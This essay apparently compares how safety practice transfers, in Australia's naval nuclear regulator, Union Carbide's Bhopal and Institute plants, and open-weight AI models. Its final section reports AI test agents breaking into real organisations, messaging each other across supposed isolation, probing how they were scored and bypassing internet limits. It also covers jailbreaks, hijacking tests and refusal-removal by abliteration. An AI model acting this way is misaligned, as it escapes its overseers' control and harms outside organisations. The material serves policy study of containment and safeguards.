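The Greens wanted the regulator to report to the health minister, as Australia's civilian nuclear regulator does. The civilian regulator's head, Gillian Hirth, accepted the government's choice but told senators that it "does present a challenge" for the Defence Minister. The Greens are right that one minister will receive both the navy's request to sail and the regulator's objection. But a second minister would help only if willing to oppose the first. Rickover's two posts worked partly because he was willing to oppose others.

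Parliament did strengthen the bill. A Defence official had admitted that someone could leave the armed forces one day and run the regulator the next. The final law requires the director-general and deputy to have been out of Defence for at least 12 months. Serving military personnel can still assist the regulator, though their commanders cannot direct that work.

The minister can give the regulator a binding order only if both national security requires it and there is an emergency to deal with. Parliament must then be told that the order exists, but not what it says. The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this power too broadly, as if either condition were enough.

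The same page praises the "impeccable safety record" of the American and British programmes. A manager at ASC, which maintains Australia's submarines, told the Senate inquiry that the two programmes had operated "without any nuclear incidents". The leak on Tireless and the falsified records on Hampton show otherwise. Australians could learn a good deal from those events, but not if they believe that the American and British programmes never made mistakes.

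Politicians were still arguing about the regulator in March 2026, when the Greens moved to disallow rules made under the Act. In *Senate Disallowance motion*, Ciccone (2026) defended the regulator as independent of the armed forces, the defence department and industry. His speech gave no example of that independence in practice, and the regulator had been operating for only four months.

### Before the first Australian submarine

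In late 2026 an Australian team of more than 30 civilian technicians spent 37 days maintaining an American submarine, USS Colorado, alongside American and British personnel. Their jobs included replacing pipe insulation and repairing valves, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's sub departs Australia after monthlong maintenance period* (2026), which mentions no work on the reactor. A full demonstration in 2027 is meant to certify that the base and its workers can support visiting submarines. Up to four American submarines and one British one will then begin operating from Western Australia in rotation.

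Australia's first simulator for steering a Virginia-class submarine has also arrived, along with other training devices. Naval Today's *Australia receives first Virginia-class submarine training systems under AUKUS* (2026) reports that technicians are expected to finish installing them in 2027. Instructors can pause an exercise to discuss a mistake and then repeat it, which gives crews some practice with emergencies they may never meet at sea.

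Australia's regulator has no Australian submarine to inspect yet, and it has no power over American or British ones. It oversees local facilities and waste, so its early licences will reveal little about whether it would stop a submarine that the government badly wanted at sea. It is also too early to judge whether Australian crews will report their own errors after their American instructors leave. Barakah's owner has at least shown that it would leave a finished reactor idle. But all four of the plant's units have been in commercial operation only since September 2024, which is too short a time to show how the plant would handle a rare emergency.

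## Bhopal and its sister plant in West Virginia

Australia has to learn its safety habits from foreign navies that keep some of their knowledge secret. A company that builds a second plant abroad should find this easier, because it owns the designs and can send its own engineers. The American chemical company Union Carbide had these advantages at Bhopal in central India, where a gas leak on the night of 2–3 December 1984 killed thousands of people. Its older plant at Institute, West Virginia, also made and stored the chemical that leaked, so comparing the two plants can show whether safety culture transfers within one firm.

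The chemical was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid used to make insecticides. It boils at 39°C, and its vapour is heavier than air and damages the lungs. MIC gives off heat when it reacts with water, and once warm it also reacts with itself, giving off more heat. Plants therefore have to keep stored MIC cold and dry.

### An imperfect copy

Union Carbide held 50.9 per cent of its Indian subsidiary, according to CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010), and Indian investors, including state-controlled banks, held the rest. The subsidiary ran the plant day to day, while the parent supplied the technology and sent inspectors. The plant opened in 1969 and started making its own MIC in 1980, according to ARIA's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014). The parent had decided to build large MIC storage tanks at the plant, according to EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union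 Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India*.

*Rethinking Bhopal*, by the process safety specialist Kenneth Bloch, explains that the builders worked from the Institute plant's blueprints but made the vent pipes from carbon steel, which is cheaper than stainless steel but rusts. Carbide's design standard required stainless steel because rust makes methyl isocyanate (MIC) turn into a solid that blocks pipes. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) attributes the choice of carbon steel to Carbide's Indian subsidiary. According to CounterPunch, Bhopal also lacked the computerised monitoring that the Institute plant had.

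At first the cheaper steel did no harm, because a constant flow of nitrogen kept air out of the pipes. But each of the pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks leaked about every 24 days, and staff stopped using them. They closed the tank vents and pushed the MIC out with nitrogen pressure instead. Air then got into the vent pipes, which rusted and clogged. Workers regularly had to flush these pipes with water, even though the pipes were connected to the tanks and MIC had to stay dry.

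Bloch reconstructed this sequence long after the accident, and some of it is inference. If he is right, it shows how copying can go wrong even when the original developer owns the copy. Avoiding the leaky pumps was a reasonable aim, since the leaks were poisonous, but someone who knew why the standard required stainless steel might have foreseen the consequences of the change.

The written rules did reach Bhopal. *The Crime of Union Carbide 02*, by Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that campaigns against the company, quotes guidance that cold storage would not prevent a violent reaction but would give staff more time to deal with one. The subsidiary's managers had the refrigeration equipment and an explanation of its purpose.

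### The 1982 survey

In May 1982 three engineers from the American parent inspected the plant. They reported no immediate danger but saw a potential for a serious release of toxic material. Their main concerns included poor maintenance of safety valves and instruments, a lack of fixed water sprays in some areas, and high staff turnover. The subsidiary drew up an action plan, and by mid-1984 it was telling the parent that it had dealt with nearly everything on the list.

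The 1982 survey identified several of the right problems two and a half years before the disaster. But the parent relied on the plant's managers to report whether they had fixed them, and a progress report on old recommendations would not reveal new hazards. In June 1984 the plant turned off the refrigeration for its MIC tanks. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *UCC's Report* calls it strange that the parent did not know about this for the next five months. The survey was internal scrutiny, not independent oversight, and it failed to alert the parent to this change.

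Nobody outside the company made up for this. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) cites a review which found that the local government knew of some safety problems but was reluctant to enforce stricter standards because it feared losing a large employer.

### Safeguard by safeguard

At 11 p.m. on 2 December an operator noticed that the pressure in tank 610 was higher than normal but still within its working range. Water had entered the tank, which held about 40 tonnes of MIC. By a quarter past midnight the pressure was rising rapidly, according to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. The operator went outside and heard the tank rumbling and its safety valve screeching.

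Most of what follows comes from Carbide's own report of March 1985, as summarised in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) and quoted in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC at about 0°C to slow any reaction | Off since June, with the MIC at 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn staff at 11°C | Disconnected |
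| Regular sampling | Detect contamination | No recorded analysis of this tank after 19 October |
| Spare tank | Hold contaminated MIC | Operators did not use it |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October |
| Flare tower | Burn any gas that got past the scrubber | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water curtain | React with gas in the open air | Corroded, and too small for such a large release |

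Turning off the refrigeration also made the temperature alarm useless, because the MIC was always warmer than the temperature that triggered it. The limit at Institute was 5°C. The scrubber may have neutralised a little of the gas, since its caustic soda was warm the next morning, but it could not control the release.

Jayaprakash's *The Crime of Union Carbide 07* reports the missing analyses, quoting the company's investigators. The National Research Council lists reduced staffing and high turnover among the causes, and a trade union mission in 1985 reported that the MIC unit's crew had fallen from twelve operators a shift to six.

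More than 40 tons of MIC escaped over a poor, crowded district where most people were asleep. The National Research Council puts immediate deaths at nearly 3,800. AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* estimates 5,000 within 48 hours and up to 20,000 in all. The death toll depends partly on how many people lived next to the plant, so it is a poor measure of how much less safe the plant was than the one at Institute.

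Carbide's health and safety director said in March 1985 that the plant had seven safeguards against such an accident, which were roughly those in the table without the water curtain. Suppose that water got into a tank once a year and that each safeguard failed one time in ten. If the failures were independent, the yearly chance of a release would be

1 × (1/10)⁷ = 10⁻⁷,

or once in ten million years. Bloch gives that figure as an example of what companies might require today. But the refrigeration, the temperature alarm and the pipe to the spare tank all depended on one circulation pump, which broke down several times a year. Taking such dependencies into account, he estimates one release in the plant's first ten years. The actual release came in the fifth.

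Bloch admits that his analysis benefits from hindsight. The analysis also describes the plant as designed, before anyone had turned off a safeguard. If the tanks at Institute also depended on a single pump, then Carbide not only failed to pass on its standards to Bhopal but also passed on a weakness in its own design.

Lack of money, rather than poor safety culture, may explain the rest. Production stoppages made it hard for the Bhopal plant to compete, and CounterPunch attributes the loss of trained staff to cost-cutting. A profitable plant might have kept its refrigeration running even if its safety culture was no better. But saving money on refrigeration while the tanks were still full shows that cost took priority over safety.

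### A warning that stayed in West Virginia

On 11 September 1984, less than three months before the disaster, Carbide's safety inspectors finished a report on the MIC unit at Institute. They warned that water could leak into a storage tank and start a runaway reaction, and that staff might respond too slowly to save the tank. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, released the report in January 1985. *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him saying the report described "the exact same thing that happened in Bhopal".

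The company replied that it had no reason to send the report to Bhopal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat*, its safety director, Jackson Browning, said the main flaw was a cooling system that could leak water into the tanks, and that Bhopal did not use such a system. Bloch's diagram of the Bhopal plant casts doubt on this, because it shows a condenser from which cooling water could have reached the tanks along the same route. Even if Browning was right about the equipment, the warning about a slow response applied to any plant with a large tank of MIC.

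Browning also said that Institute had removed the risk with a "simple change in procedures". If so, incident reporting worked well within the American plant, but the warning was not passed on to Bhopal. The warning may not have prevented the disaster, since Bhopal's managers already had written guidance on contamination and had turned off the refrigeration anyway. Still, headquarters could easily have written to ask whether their tanks were cold.

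### The sabotage theory

Carbide's investigators could not at first establish how the water got in. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard handbook, notes that they had limited access to documents and staff. The company later endorsed a 1988 paper in which Ashok Kalelkar, of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, argued that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose. He thought that workers washing pipes could not have caused the leak, because the water would have had to fill a long stretch of pipe that investigators later found dry.

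In the rival account, water used to wash pipes flowed back into the tank through leaking valves because nobody had inserted a safety plate to block it. The trial court in Bhopal accepted this account, according to BTW Media, a news site. Bloch adds that workers routinely replaced pressure gauges with hose connections when they flushed the vent pipes. If they did, a missing gauge and a nearby hose are weak evidence of sabotage. The company never publicly named a saboteur, and Bloch thinks co-workers would have reported one.

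Pipe washing seems a more likely cause than sabotage, although it doesn't easily explain the dry pipe. Which one it was matters less for safety culture than for legal blame, because even if a saboteur put water into the tank, the plant had already turned off the refrigeration in June and let the sampling lapse in October.

### How safe was the parent?

In January 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that the Institute plant had recorded 28 MIC leaks between 1980 and 1984. The agency put one of them at 840 pounds. Browning said that figure was a miscalculation and that the other 27 leaks were too small to report. American law required a report of any leak above one pound.

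Carbide stopped making MIC at Institute after Bhopal and later started again. In August 1985, soon after the restart, the plant released aldicarb oxime, another insecticide ingredient, and about 100 people went to hospital. Nobody died, and the leak was far smaller than Bhopal's, but it happened when Carbide had every reason to be careful, with Congress and the press watching. The American plant was clearly safer than the Indian one, but it had safety failings of its own, so the disaster at Bhopal was not simply a failure to export good American practice.

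### What owners had to report

The leaks at Bhopal and Institute led Congress to pass the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. The act required plant owners to tell state and local officials which hazardous chemicals they kept, notify them of significant releases, and report their toxic emissions every year. Owners could withhold trade secrets only if the EPA agreed. Each area set up a committee to plan for emergencies.

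The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 went further and led to rules on how companies ran their plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a process safety standard in 1992. It requires companies to analyse the hazards of each dangerous process, train its operators, review changes before making them, and begin investigating within 48 hours any near-accident that could have caused a catastrophic release. Under a separate EPA programme, owners also submit a worst-case scenario and a five-year accident history. The 1990 law also created the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate.

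These laws made it harder for a company to leave its neighbours unaware of an internal warning, as Carbide had done at Institute in 1984. But while a local emergency committee could ask for the information it needed to make its plan, it had no right to take part in a plant's hazard reviews.

### The explosion of 2008

The Institute plant changed owners three times after Bhopal and was operating each time. The French company Rhône-Poulenc bought it in 1986, Aventis took over in 2000 through a merger, and the German company Bayer acquired it in 2002. In 1993, under Rhône-Poulenc, an explosion killed one worker, and investigators recommended stricter rules for bypassing interlocks, the automatic controls that block an unsafe step.

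On 28 August 2008, another explosion in the same unit killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains how it happened. The vessel that exploded was used to break down leftover insecticide in hot solvent. Operators had to fill it with clean solvent, heat this to 135°C, and only then add the waste. An interlock kept the waste valve closed until the solvent was hot enough.

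The heater could reach only about 130°C, so some operators had got used to bypassing the interlock and letting the reaction supply the last few degrees, which had always worked. Supervisors commonly left the system logged in under their passwords during start-ups, which made other controls easy to bypass. That August the crew was restarting the unit with an unfamiliar control system, and nobody had put clean solvent in the vessel. The emergency vent could handle about 1 per cent insecticide, but the vessel contained at least 40 per cent.

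A tank that could hold 37,000 pounds of MIC, about 17 tonnes, stood 70 feet away. Its safeguards were much better than Bhopal's, with backup power for the refrigeration, a coolant that did not react with MIC, and a steel mesh blanket that stopped flying debris. But the nearby MIC detectors were out of order, and the board found that the blanket's frame offered only marginal protection against something the size of the heavy vessel, which happened to fly in the other direction.

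Bayer, the site's third owner since Carbide, had therefore inherited the lesson about interlocks on paper but not in practice. Inheritance only partly explains this, because between 2004 and 2007 Bayer itself removed the supervisors who worked alongside each shift. The board concluded that managers were too remote from the work to know that interlocks were being bypassed.

Government oversight was weak. OSHA inspected the plant in 2005, found faults and accepted Bayer's written assurance that it had corrected them. Some of the corrections were inadequate, so OSHA's trust was misplaced, as the parent company's trust in Bhopal's progress reports had been. The EPA evaluated the plant three times between 2005 and 2007 and took no action against it. Three weeks before the explosion, an internal memo listed 48 unresolved safety items.

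Bayer also tried to limit what the public learned. Its claim that many documents contained secrets about maritime security delayed a public meeting about the accident. Its president later admitted to Congress that the company had made the claim partly to avoid a debate about MIC. Congress responded in 2009 by forbidding this use of the security rules.

Some American state and local governments had already given inspectors more power. A law New Jersey passed in response to Bhopal allowed the state to order a dangerous plant to stop operating. Contra Costa County in California inspected its refineries and chemical plants every three years, charged their owners for the inspections, and required them to assess their own safety culture. The county counted 11 major accidents and releases in 2001 and none in 2009. The drop is encouraging, but the programme covered only a handful of plants and the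 county was evaluating its own programme.

Carbide had looked for alternatives to MIC since 1976 but had found none it considered good enough. In 1985 DuPont began making MIC at its plant in La Porte, Texas, by a method that used it up immediately, so the plant did not need to store it. Rhône-Poulenc studied this method for Institute in 1989 but did not adopt it, possibly because of patents. In January 2011 Bayer announced that it would stop making and storing MIC at Institute. The economic historian Tyabji attributes this decision to new laws and pressure from workers and residents.

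If a plant has no storage tank, its neighbours' safety depends much less on the next owner's habits, but its workers' safety still depends on those habits. In 2014 a different toxic gas killed four employees at DuPont's plant in La Porte.

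## AI developers that copy, buy or follow

Union Carbide could have warned Bhopal by letter, because it owned both plants and knew who ran them. The publisher of an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters others can download, run and modify, often does not know who its users are and so cannot warn them.

In November 2026 two US House committees, including the Homeland Security Committee (2026), reported that American firms widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Firms adapt the models, rename them and build them into other products. This also happens in Japan, where Rakuten launched its AI 3.0 in March 2026 as the country's largest model. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on V3, a model from the Chinese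 company DeepSeek. If DeepSeek announced a dangerous fault in V3, Rakuten's customers might not realise that the warning applied to them.

### What an acquirer gets

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers its developer adjusts during training. Downloading them is one way to acquire another developer's work.

| Route | What the acquirer gets | What it does not get, or may lose |
|---|---|---|
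| Downloading open weights | The whole model, including its trained refusals | The developer's monitoring, records and staff |
| Distillation | Abilities that show in the model's answers, perhaps with some refusals | Everything the answers do not reveal |
| Hiring | The tacit knowledge of a few people | The colleagues and rules they worked with |
| Spin-off | A group used to working together | The parent's systems and records |
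| Buying a company | Models, staff, records and monitoring | Safety staff, if the new owner cuts their jobs |

Distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, resembles copying a bomb from a specimen. The copier sees which questions the original answers but not why its developer taught it to refuse others. A copier who mainly wants coding ability has little reason to ask dangerous questions, so the new training data may contain few refusals. The House committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had collected the outputs of American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Its report is a political document that argues for an American alternative to Chinese models, so its account of Chinese motives warrants some caution.

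Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known spin-off. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and in 2023 it published the industry's first detailed safety framework. Its founders brought years of shared experience with them, much as trained specialists brought good habits home to China's civilian nuclear laboratories. But OpenAI staff who worried about safety were probably more likely to leave for Anthropic, so the case is weak evidence of what an average group of departing staff would take with them.

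Hiring a few researchers is less likely to transfer a whole safety routine, because a review before release works only if colleagues also take part. A company that buys a rival gets those colleagues, but it can then remove some of them, as Bayer did at Institute.

### Refusals and the system around the model

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads them also gets the refusals, but can then change the parameters again. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal activity linked to refusing. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), this weakened the refusals but left the model able to do most of its normal tasks. The House committee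 estimates that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

A strong link in a warhead is harder to remove than a safeguard in an AI model, because whoever removes it has to open the weapon and may ruin it. Someone who damages a copy of an AI model can delete it and start again from the original file.

Companies that keep their weights private add further safeguards outside the model. Separate programs check requests and answers, and staff can investigate suspicious accounts and close them. The company can release a model first to a few trusted customers, and can withdraw it if it discovers a serious problem. These safeguards run on the company's computers or depend on its staff, so none of them are in the weights. A firm that downloads a model can build its own monitoring, but the model will run just as well without it, and the developer cannot recall copies.

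Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Unsafe at any AUC* that testing a component cannot establish safety, because safety depends on the people, incentives and organisations around the component. One of their examples is Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences, and fatal accidents followed. A bank would make a similar mistake if it modified a model and removed its external filters, but still relied on the developer's published safety tests.

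### Government tests of open-weight models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese AI models with American ones. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in five fields, including two sets that were not public, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek reported results level with those of models released two months earlier. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible.

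CAISI measures ability much as an exam board might. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the chance of success to be

1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

On the published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving the same task were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). This gap complicates any comparison of safety, because a model that lacks the skill to complete an attack may look harmless even if its safeguards are weak. The evaluation of V4 Pro covered ability and cost but not safeguards.

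CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, was the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. The tests, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), included jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals, and hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

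| Test | Design | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose, with and without a public jailbreak | Refused most |
| Developing attacks as an agent | 10 long tasks with no openly harmful purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions | Answered more than American models, fewer than other Chinese ones |
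| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 attacks for each situation | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated search for new attacks | Resisted longer than other open-weight models, less long than American ones |

GLM-5.2's cyber refusals therefore depended heavily on whether the user admitted to a bad purpose. A criminal could simply leave the purpose out.

CAISI ran the American models with the outside filters that ordinary customers face, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on CAISI's servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its own service. The comparison with American models is therefore an unfair test of how careful Z.ai is, but it accurately shows what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 receives. CAISI also tested no version with the refusals removed, so its results understate how easily a determined user could misuse the model.

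Chinese models have since become much better at cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent in a joint British and American assessment published by CAISI in July. The best American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

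Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best private models in cyber ability. The gap for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

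### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help attackers as well as defenders, and held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

Anthropic had done something similar in April with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it considered able to build sophisticated attacks on its own. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai may have copied the idea, which it could have done from Anthropic's public announcement without any contact between the companies. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before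 using their most capable cyber models. After two weeks, anyone could download GLM-5.3 under a licence that allows almost any use.

The two weeks do not seem to have produced strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open weights. However, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks set by the security firm Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

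In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference small enough to be chance. The similar results also fit CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, because Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic's limited release therefore gave defenders a head start of months, which a careful first developer could not extend once another company published a model with similar abilities.

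Attackers are already using open-weight models. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with another model, so it is unclear how much the open weights contributed.

### Safety frameworks on paper and in practice

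Written safety rules have spread faster than safeguards. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three list dangerous abilities to test for and link them to stronger precautions. Also in May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. They included Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek. Meta published a framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft.

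A company can copy this kind of document in weeks, since the originals are public. Putting it into practice takes testers, time and managers who will accept a delay. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2's cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Two months later, Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights, which moved its practice closer to the promises made in Seoul. But the scores measured how well the model could attack, and Z.ai still released the model with safeguards that outsiders found easy to get around.

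Courts might eventually push later AI companies to adopt the precautions of the first ones. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American judges decide negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. In 1932 a tugboat owner lost a case because his boat had no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. By the same reasoning, a court could treat the precautions of a few leading AI companies as the standard for all. It would find it harder to apply that standard to a foreign company that gives its model away.

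### Agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its own agents. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

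OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Publishing such findings is a good example of incident reporting. But METR investigated after the event and had no power to stop OpenAI's tests, so its work was not independent oversight in the strict sense.

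On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The incidents went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The timing of the July disclosure suggests that the attack on Hugging Face may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. If so, a lesson passed between rivals within two weeks, but the public did not learn of the earliest breach for about three months.

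Both companies stopped some work afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August, but its measures did not fix the problem of keeping agents contained. On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused more of its work.

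Some outside testing firms examine models from several developers. Irregular, for example, has assessed both GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such a firm can pass lessons from one developer to the next, but it can also spread a fault if it reuses a faulty test set-up.

The attack on Hugging Face also produced an argument for open weights. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help deal with OpenAI's agents, according to ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warned that the safeguards on private models can block defenders investigating an attack. The Army had raised a similar objection to Sandia's safety switches.

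### Are later developers less careful?

Refusals are weaker in the Chinese models than in the American ones in most of these tests, but the worst documented failures to keep agents under control are American. The Straits Times reports that a Reuters review found at least 20 studies of deception, hidden failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but no evidence that any of the agents had escaped its operator's control.

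*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprint of a Wired article, may complicate that result. It mentions an escape reported by independent security researchers and links to a story about Kimi K3. Both accounts could be right, because an escape in a researcher's test may not count as an escape from the control of a company using the model.

Even if no Chinese agent were known to have escaped, that would be weak evidence that Chinese developers contain their agents better. Less capable agents are less likely to escape, and GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. Chinese developers may also run fewer dangerous tests, or not disclose the escapes they find. As with nuclear weapons, a company that looks for accidents and publishes them can appear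 less safe than one that does neither.

Jeffrey Ding, whose theory about sharing safety technology was discussed in the Soviet case, has also questioned the idea that China must be careless because it is catching up. In a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, he says that China has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. This record counts against explaining weak AI safeguards by national character, just as Onagawa counted against that kind of explanation in Japan. It is less useful for predicting how Chinese AI companies will behave, because airlines and power reactors operate under licences and their industries have decades of accidents to learn from, whereas Z.ai could publish GLM-5.3 after a delay it chose itself.

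Commercial strategy also explains part of the difference. Keeping a model's weights private protects both the safeguards and the income of a company that sells access to it, but a company that wants developers to adopt its model widely gains by removing restrictions, whatever its engineers think about safety. Z.ai's weak safeguards may therefore come more from its decision to publish the weights than from careless habits, though it made that decision knowing what the model could do.

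In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did not have a reliable way to contain agents, so they could not have passed one on. A later developer that copied their test procedures exactly would have copied this weakness in containment too.

### A permissive action link for AI

Some researchers have suggested an AI counterpart to the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions the idea in its review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. How well such a lock would work depends on where it is placed.

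A lock inside an open-weight model would have the same problem as a trained refusal, because the user has the whole model and can try to remove the lock for as long as they like, on as many copies as they like. Pakistan's technical teams can probably bypass their own simple locks too, but they would have to do it on a real warhead while the army watched.

A private model already has something close to a PAL, because the company decides who may use it and can cut them off. This control protects against outsiders more than against the company itself. It would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI had authorised the test and its agents then went beyond it. An environmental sensing device, which lets a weapon arm only during a real delivery, is perhaps a better guide to test safety. The AI equivalent would keep an agent's attack tools switched off unless the system could confirm that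 the agent was inside a closed test network.

Locks could also be built into the hardware. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced computer chips much as governments control the uranium and plutonium for bombs. Nobody can download a chip, so a lock built into one would be harder to evade by copying. But the same chip can run a medical model or a hacking agent, and dangerous calculations would be hard to distinguish from safe ones.

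A PAL is also useful only if some people, such as a rogue officer, are not authorised to use the weapon. GLM-5.3's licence lets almost everyone use the model, so a similar lock would keep out almost nobody unless Z.ai first changed its policy.

Sharing a lock with a rival was attractive in 1962 because it made Soviet weapons harder to misuse without making them more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some AI safety work, by contrast, can also make models more capable. RAND therefore considers it safer for the United States to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China than to give technical help. The incidents of 2026 would be a suitable subject, because telling a rival that test agents found a way to reach the internet, and that a company failed to notice for a week, reveals little about how to build a better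 model.

### Where nuclear comparisons fail

Hatz lists several common objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies develop it, outsiders cannot easily detect it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. She replies that the comparison can still be useful, because a difference between the two may show why a policy that worked for bombs would fail for AI. The PAL is a good example.

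Kierans and colleagues prefer to compare AI with civil nuclear power, where operators run a useful technology that could cause a catastrophe. They note that a nuclear operator is liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility for misuse. Kroll and colleagues, by contrast, think that worrying about hypothetical future systems distracts from how accidents arise in systems people already use. This disagreement matters less in practice since real agents broke out during tests. Those agents caused the kind of harm that Kierans and colleagues worried about, through the kind of ordinary failures that Kroll and colleagues study.

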